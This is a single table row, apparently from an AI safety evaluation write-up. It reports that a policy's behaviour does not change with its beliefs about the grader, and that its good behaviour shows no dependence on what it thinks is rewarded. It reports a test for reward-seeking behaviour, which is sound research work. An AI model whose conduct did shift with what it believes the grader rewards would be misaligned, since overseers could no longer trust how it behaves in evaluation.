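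| Behaviour stays the same when beliefs about the grader change | On those tasks, there is no sign that good behaviour depends on what the policy thinks is rewarded. |
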